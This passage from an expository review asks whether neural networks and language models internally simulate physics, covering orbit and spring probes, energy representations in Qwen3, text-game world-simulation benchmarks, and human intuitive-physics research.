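The bins also cause a more basic problem, because they are too wide for two or three successive weekly positions to reveal the force on a distant planet. Each bin is about 2.1 million km wide. The Sun's pull changes the distance that the Earth covers along each axis from one week to the next by at most about one bin. For a planet 26 times further out, the change is about 1/700 of a bin, so the network has to use a long stretch of the planet's path.

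The second design choice was how to keep predictions stable. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with plain numerical coordinates, but small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to handle imperfect input. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every training set size.

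The network still did not represent forces precisely. Whether it did depended on the third choice, how many past positions it could use. When the time step is short, Newton's law requires only the latest two, which together give the position and the velocity. The team compared networks that could use 100 positions with networks that could use two, and probed both for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse.

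| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The team concludes that the network with two positions is Newtonian and the one with 100 is Keplerian. The contrast is striking, but the force result is weaker than it looks. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are three successive positions, the acceleration at the middle one is approximately

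(r₃ − 2r₂ + r₁)/Δt²,

where Δt is the time between them. On a circular orbit of radius 1 with the team's time step of 0.2, this gives 0.997, and the true value is 1. The formula is only a weighted sum. So if the activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can recover the force even if the network never computed it separately. The approximation breaks down when a planet passes close to the Sun, so it probably doesn't explain the whole score.

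The team did not edit the force encoded in the activations, so it is unknown whether the network uses it. They also gave every orbit the same central mass, so the network needed to learn only one pull for each distance. The data included no orbits around a heavier star, which would have distinguished Newton's law of gravitation from Kepler's laws.

The networks given a longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone therefore does little to push a network with a long history toward computing forces. Ordinary language models split numbers into tokens and can use thousands of earlier tokens, and precise forces did not appear in these networks under the same conditions.

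### A mass on a spring

A much simpler system let Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) go beyond probes and test whether a network uses a particular physical rule. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* studies the harmonic oscillator, such as a mass bouncing on a spring without friction. If x is the mass's displacement from its resting point, its acceleration is −ω²x, where a larger ω means faster oscillation.

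They trained 25 small transformers, with 1 to 5 layers and 2 to 32 activations per layer. Each received a list of positions and velocities at regular intervals and had to predict the next pair. Both ω and the interval Δt varied between lists, and the network had to infer their effect from the earlier entries.

The researchers considered three methods that the networks might use. A linear multistep method combines several recent positions and velocities with their rates of change. A Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds smaller and smaller corrections for velocity, acceleration and so on. The third method, the matrix exponential, gives the exact next state:

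x′ = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

v′ = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt).

For a given spring and time step, the four numbers that multiply x and v are fixed and form a 2-by-2 matrix. Suppose ω is 2 and the mass starts at rest at x = 1. After half a second, the exact position is 0.540, and a Taylor expansion with terms up to Δt³ gives 0.5. After two seconds, the exact position is −0.654, but the same expansion gives −7. Many of the training examples had long steps like this, so training would have favored the exact method.

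Each method requires its own coefficients, so the researchers looked for those coefficients in the activations. They measured how well a probe could read the coefficients, whether networks that represented them better also made better predictions, and how much of the variation in the activations the coefficients explained. Finally, they replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the coefficients alone and checked whether the network could still predict the motion.

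| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of probe score with accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

Guessing here means always predicting the average, which is easy to beat. In a more demanding test, the researchers changed the coefficients to match a different time step and checked whether the network then predicted the motion for that step. In the two networks shown, this worked best with the matrix exponential. The researchers suspect that the other two methods scored as well as they did only because their coefficients are related to the matrix. When they built artificial activations from the matrix alone, the other methods got similar scores on the first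 and third tests.

This is the best evidence so far for an update rule with physical variables. The matrix converts the position and velocity at one moment into those at the next, and applying it twice gives the same result as a single step twice as long. A network that uses it therefore meets the looser version of the updating condition, and the replacement experiments suggest that many of these networks do use it.

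The task was unusually easy, though. The network received the full state at every step, so it didn't have to infer velocity or any other hidden quantity. It also didn't need to represent a spring, because two past steps give four equations for the four numbers in the matrix, and solving them works for any system with a rule of this linear form, including an electrical circuit. The network therefore may not represent the frequency separately from the time step.

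Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the analysis for springs with friction, whose bouncing gradually dies away. The matrix explained at most 16% of the variation in the activations, even though a spring with friction also has an exact matrix and the same method should work. The researchers caution that their finding may not generalise.

### Predicting numbers from a prompt

Language models trained on ordinary text can continue a list of measurements without any extra training. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave LLaMA-2 lists of about 1,000 numbers with no instructions and compared its probabilities for the next number with the true ones. One of the systems was the logistic map, a simple model of population growth:

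xₙ₊₁ = 3.9xₙ(1 − xₙ).

A value of 0.1 leads to 0.351, and 0.5 leads to 0.975. The researchers added a little noise to x before each step. Near 0.1, the formula magnifies the noise about threefold, but at 0.5 the curve is flat and the noise has almost no effect. LLaMA-2 predicted the next value and how uncertain that value was, and its predictions became steadily more accurate as the list grew longer. It could hardly have memorised the answers, because there are about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of this length.

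Despite the paper's title, the model didn't need the governing formula to do this. To predict what follows 0.351, it could find earlier numbers close to 0.351 and use what came after them, including how much that varied. With hundreds of earlier numbers to search, this would work well. The experiments give this explanation some support, because LLaMA-2's accuracy improved at a similar rate to that of simple statistical models fitted to the same data. The paper leaves the mechanism open. A better test would omit all values near 0.351 from the prompt, so that this method would fail.

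Vafa's team tested whether three more recent models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could infer forces from orbits. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The team told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the values were forces.

In the team's published example, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 astronomical units from its sun, and the distance falls to 25.6 by the last position. A model that applied the inverse-square law would multiply the force by (27.0/25.6)² and get about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The law appears in many textbooks, so it was surely in the training data of all three models, but most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better, but it shows that a model can be trained on text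 that states a law and still fail to apply the law to numbers that follow it.

### Does a language model use energy to forecast motion?

None of these tests on language models examined the models' activations. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, examined those of Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model. They simulated three masses joined in a line by two springs and listed the masses' positions in the prompt for 32 to 512 time steps. The model then predicted the third mass's position for another 32 steps, while the prompt kept supplying the true positions of the other two. Its predictions were more accurate with a longer history.

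The researchers recorded activations just before each prediction and looked for ones that correlated with physical quantities. They found correlations with kinetic energy, the potential energy stored in the springs, and total energy. These were strongest in the middle layers and increased with longer histories and larger models. The correlations with kinetic and potential energy were also higher in successful forecasts than in failed ones.

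The evidence for total energy is the least convincing. Without friction, total energy stays constant within each simulation, so the 20 successful simulations the researchers used give only 20 different values. Among thousands of activations, some will correlate strongly with almost any 20 numbers. The researchers compared energy with random numbers to rule out chance, but the comparison is fair only if they used a single random number throughout each simulation. Kinetic and potential energy change from moment to moment, so their correlations are harder to dismiss, though they might still reflect something simpler, such as how much the recent numbers in the input vary.

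To test whether the model uses the energy-related activations, the team estimated how much each one contributed to the predicted digits. They multiplied the activation by its gradient, which measures how strongly a tiny change in the activation would affect the prediction. In successful forecasts, middle-layer activations that correlated more strongly with energy also tended to contribute more, but this pattern was absent in failed forecasts. In most of the failures, the model predicted an almost constant position, so the difference may be specific to that mistake.

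Song and colleagues conclude that the energy representations are functionally relevant to the forecast. Their method shows that these activations influence the output, but not that they do so by carrying information about energy. An activation could also track the size of recent swings and influence the forecast only for that reason. The researchers did not change the encoded energy, partly because it was unclear how to construct a direction that would do so. A direct test would be to raise the encoded energy halfway through and check whether the predicted swings widened by the right amount.

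Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, ran a closely related experiment on much simpler networks that were not language models. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state from its present state. A linear probe could read the pendulum's energy from the activations almost perfectly. When they replaced the encoded energy with the value from a different swing, the predicted next state hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. They also trained a new output on the same activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing. The same edit strongly affected this prediction, with a correlation of 0.97.

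The preprint calls for some caution because it also reports an impossible correlation of −1.02. But the pendulum result makes physical sense. The present angle and angular velocity determine the next state, so a network that has both can predict it without the energy. Energy alone would not be enough, because a pendulum swinging left through its lowest point has the same energy as one swinging right at the same speed.

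A simulation of Qwen's three masses would also need their positions and velocities. Song's team also looked for the position and velocity of the third mass. In successful forecasts, activations that correlated more strongly with these quantities generally did not contribute more to the prediction, and in the lower layers hardly any activation correlated strongly with the velocity. The model may spread this information over many activations, in which case checking them one at a time would miss it. Still, this study found the least evidence of use for the variables that a simulation would have to update.

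## Predicting everyday physical events from text

The prompts about springs and orbits listed positions at regular intervals. Ordinary text rarely contains anything like that. A novel might mention that someone dropped a glass on a stone floor, and a language model has to continue from those few words.

### What text contains about falling and breaking

People have written a great deal about what happens to objects. Novels describe glasses breaking and soup boiling over, physics textbooks explain why, and some accounts describe how objects fall on the Moon. Learning a few general regularities would help a network predict all this text, so a network might well learn them in training.

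A language model can predict everyday physical events from word associations, without simulating them. After "dropped", "glass" and "stone floor", the word "shattered" is likely in much the same way that "butter" is likely after "bread and". Unusual cases help a little more in distinguishing simulation from association. If someone drops the glass onto a pile of pillows, "dropped" and "glass" still make "shattered" more likely, but the glass should survive. Even then, text describes many soft landings, so a model that answers correctly may only have learned more specific associations.

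The best evidence that models use more than general word knowledge to predict physical events comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different correct answers. For example, one version described a calm lake and the other ploughed earth, and the model had to predict whether the surface reflects or absorbs sunlight. The models averaged 81% on the physical tasks.

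For each task, the team estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most and replaced their activations with those from the twin problem. Replacing the activations for one physical task lowered accuracy by 16.0% on other physical tasks, but by only 4.1% on tasks of other kinds. GPT-2 can represent what physical words mean, but it failed the reasoning tasks and had no such separation between the three kinds of reasoning.

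So these models use some of the same internal mechanisms to answer different physical questions, and their answers depend on those mechanisms. The mechanisms could still consist of facts and rules rather than a simulation. How well a lake reflects sunlight is a fixed property, like the colour of a banana, so a model can get it right without simulating any change over time.

### GPT-4 and the cup in the sink

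Predicting the next state directly is a closer test. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, recorded 76,369 state transitions from 31 text games about science and common sense. GPT-4 received a list of every object with its properties, an action and, in most versions, the rules of the game. It had to write out the new state or list what had changed.

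In one game, the player turns on a sink with a cup in it. The direct effect is that the sink is on. The environment then changes on its own as water fills the cup. The table gives GPT-4's best scores across the different ways of presenting the task.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Nothing changes | Something changes | Something changes, no rules given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 90.2% | 77.1% | 70.8% |
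| What the environment does next | 93.8% | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| Both together | 73.9% | 59.9% | 54.1% |

"Turn on the sink" almost states its own direct effect, so a model can largely predict that effect from word associations. The action doesn't mention the cup, so to predict that the cup fills, GPT-4 had to combine the running water with the cup's position. It failed at this kind of prediction about half the time. When it had to predict direct effects and environmental changes together, it also tended to omit the environmental changes, even some that it got right when asked about those alone.

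The drop to 24.4% without rules is not a clear measure of GPT-4's knowledge of physics, because the games have rules that can't be worked out from physics, such as how many degrees a pot of water gains per turn. Many of the errors involved arithmetic on quantities such as temperature.

Four of the paper's authors also tried the task, on five games that GPT-4 had found especially hard. They averaged 80% on a sample chosen so that GPT-4 would score about 50%. People can evidently do the task, but the way the sample was chosen makes the size of their lead over GPT-4 hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was an unreliable simulator, since at 59.9% accuracy per step, it would get ten steps in a row right only 0.6% of the time (0.599¹⁰).

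### Newer models

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) still describes prompted language models as unreliable world simulators, but it relies on the 2024 results. More recent models do better in some settings. In *From Word to World* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues asked models to predict the next message in a household game and a science game, with either no examples or three. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real message exactly.

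| | Household, no examples | Household, three examples | Science, no examples | Science, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.2% | 63.8% | 40.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 67.1% | 13.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7% | 77.0% | 56.8% | 73.1% |

GPT-5 is a far stronger model than GPT-4o mini, yet it did much worse without examples. Three examples can't have taught it much about how the world works, so many of its failures probably resulted from the game's exact wording. Low scores on such tests therefore make models seem to know less than they do.

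A model with 7 billion parameters reached 99.9% and 98.6% after further training on 40,000 recorded games of each kind. Plans that succeeded inside this trained model mostly worked in the real games too. This shows that a language model can learn the behaviour of a small, regular world from text. The team also credits language models with "internal latent dynamics", but it measured only outputs, and local rules could be enough to predict much of a small game with fixed phrases.

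Current models still have great trouble predicting changes in the state of software. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full state of a simulated service, such as a fund manager's database, along with a command and the code that carries it out. The models answered with their reasoning modes off. They predicted the new state correctly at least 99% of the time when the command changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. With five or more simultaneous changes, the models often answered that nothing had changed.

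Some of those changes were impossible to predict, such as a timestamp taken from the clock, so the scores again make the models look worse than they are. A more worrying problem is that the models often wrote the correct confirmation message for a command but got the state wrong. For four of the models, this error made up 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes. A fluent and correct sentence about an event is therefore poor evidence that the model has worked out the event's consequences.

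*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests models in worlds that keep changing by themselves. The models had to predict which variables would change and to what values, with a score of 1 for finding every change and adding no false ones. GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen-3.8 Flash and DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored between 0.32 and 0.40 when they predicted several stretches in a row without learning what had happened. They scored between 0.41 and 0.52 when they controlled a character and saw the outcome after each prediction. This resembles GPT-4's difficulty with the cup, but either the feedback or control of the character could explain the higher scores. The test covers only six worlds.

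### How psychologists look for simulation in people

People predict everyday events without equations, and psychologists have long argued about how they do it. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* summarises an older theory that people learn rules from experience and extend them to similar cases. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall off a table would expect a half-supported plate to fall too.

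In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people predict physical events by mentally running something like a video game's physics engine. Their best-known example is judging whether a stack of blocks will topple. *Life and Understanding* describes the proposed engine as using only elementary physics and rough calculations. It runs several times to produce statistical samples.

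The samples matter because an onlooker misjudges positions slightly. Suppose a block lies near the edge of a table with its centre half a centimetre inside the edge. It will stay, because a block tips only when its centre is past the edge. But if the onlooker's errors have a standard deviation of one centimetre, and each run starts from a slightly different guess of the block's position, the block falls in about 31% of runs. With its centre two centimetres inside the edge, it falls in about 2%. An exact simulation predicts that the block will stay in both cases, whereas people should be less sure of the first.

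Human predictions match noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, and *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* adds that simplified simulations can even reproduce people's mistakes. But it also points out that sufficiently general rules might explain the same results. In the block example, applying the rule "it falls if its centre is past the edge" to the same uncertain positions also gives 31% and 2%, without simulating any movement.

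Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, objected that simulation models of physical reasoning are too weak, because people reach many physical conclusions that simulation could reach only inefficiently or not at all. For example, most people know that water stays in a sealed bottle however hard someone shakes it, without needing to work out where the water goes. They also objected that the models are too strong, because people make large, systematic errors that a simulation would not make. They concluded that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about objects.

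In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2020) found an error of this kind. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely an event was, or how likely it was together with a second event. If someone imagines 20 runs and the first event happens in 12, both can happen in at most 12. Yet the 60 people in the first experiment consistently rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts. A second experiment with 180 people ruled out several other explanations.

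*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in some new tasks but not in others. The error could also be compatible with simulation if people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant, and mentioning a second event changes which parts those are. But *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people also routinely lose track of which object is which and often put the events they predict in the wrong order, which are further difficulties for the simulation account.

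So it is unsettled how much people simulate, and agreement with human answers can't establish that a language model does.

### Which signs carry over to language models

Graded judgements are one possible sign that a language model simulates physical events. But a model's answers are always graded, because it assigns a probability to every token, so the grades are evidence of simulation only if they depend on the right quantity. For example, the probability of "falls" should rise as a described block sticks out further over an edge, and should stay the same when the block changes from red to blue. Even a perfect result could be explained by a rule about the block's centre instead of a simulation.

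The number of steps a task takes is better evidence of simulation in people than in language models. When Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people in 1971 whether two drawings showed the same object, people took longer to answer the further they had to rotate one object in their minds. This test doesn't transfer directly to language models, because a forward pass goes through the same layers however hard the question is, but researchers can look at the models' errors instead.

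In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a program's output without running it. They tested each program with two inputs, one of which made it run longer. In 2,397 comparisons on Python programs, models got the shorter run right and the longer one wrong 528 times, and the reverse happened 147 times. Models that traced programs step by step, with some chance of error at each step, would produce this pattern. But the longer runs also involved different numbers and branches, and a further analysis did not find that run length reliably predicted errors after controlling for other differences.

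A model could also get the output of one of the programs by using a shortcut. The program loops through a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running total. The longer input is "01" repeated 501 times, and after K repetitions the total is K(K + 1). Anyone who notices this can multiply 501 by 502 to get the correct output, 251,502, without following the loop through its 1,002 steps.

Consistent answers across different versions of a question are harder to produce without simulating the physics. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a task from research on how people imagine machines in motion. They described pulley systems in the code of a drawing program and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus how much each system reduced the force needed to lift a weight. The models chose the right answer from five options 23% to 26% of the time. The models' estimates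 rose with the number of pulleys, even though some pulleys only redirected the rope.

The models picked a working system over a jumble of the same parts about 81% of the time. When the alternative was properly connected but passed no force to the weight, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus fell to 51%, no better than guessing. A model that worked out how force travels along the rope should do equally well when the two drawings swap sides, but neither model's scores showed this consistency.

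These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. But the pulley counting suggests that a model's success could also come from a shortcut. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) considers this possibility for models that process images, which did comparatively well on pulleys and badly on other mechanical problems, perhaps for this reason.

### Three places where a simulation could run

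Suppose a chatbot correctly says how long the ball takes to fall 20 metres, and the fall was computed step by step. Those steps could have happened inside a forward pass, in a written chain of thought, or in a program that the model wrote and ran.

When the model writes a program, it only has to produce a short loop of a kind common in programming tutorials. The computer running the program carries out the steps, so the network's activations don't need to contain the ball's height at any moment of the fall.

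A chain of thought requires more of the network, because forward passes have to produce each written line. But each line needs only one small update to numbers already in the text. Success therefore shows that the network can apply the rule once to a state it has just read, but not that it can carry a state through many updates in its activations. The same is true when a model predicts what happens to a spilled drink by writing a paragraph about where the liquid goes next.

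The program study shows how much the writing contributes. The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol at a high reasoning level and at the lowest one available, and the model could not run code at either level.

| GPT-5.6 Sol had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables in the middle of a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
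| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Overall, the score was 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimal reasoning. This gap suggests that the model does most of the computation in its written reasoning, so the higher score alone doesn't show that the network can execute programs internally. Minimal reasoning lowered scores most on the questions about variables, as expected if the model can sometimes guess a program's output without following its state. But those questions required several values at once, which makes them harder for other reasons, and Chen and colleagues warn that the differences between tasks don't isolate an internal mechanism.

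A written explanation doesn't reveal the computation behind an answer either. In one of the pulley tests, GPT-4 correctly chose the working system but explained that it had more pulleys, when both systems had three.

Even with reasoning and code switched off, a model can use what it has already written in its answer, so these tests do not completely isolate a single forward pass. When GPT-4 wrote out the new state of the kitchen, it could write that the sink was on and then use that text to predict the state of the cup. The answers in *EnvSimBench* were lists of changes, so later entries could also build on earlier ones. A cleaner test would ask for a single word, such as "full" or "empty", and probe the activations for information about the running water and the cup before the model writes anything.
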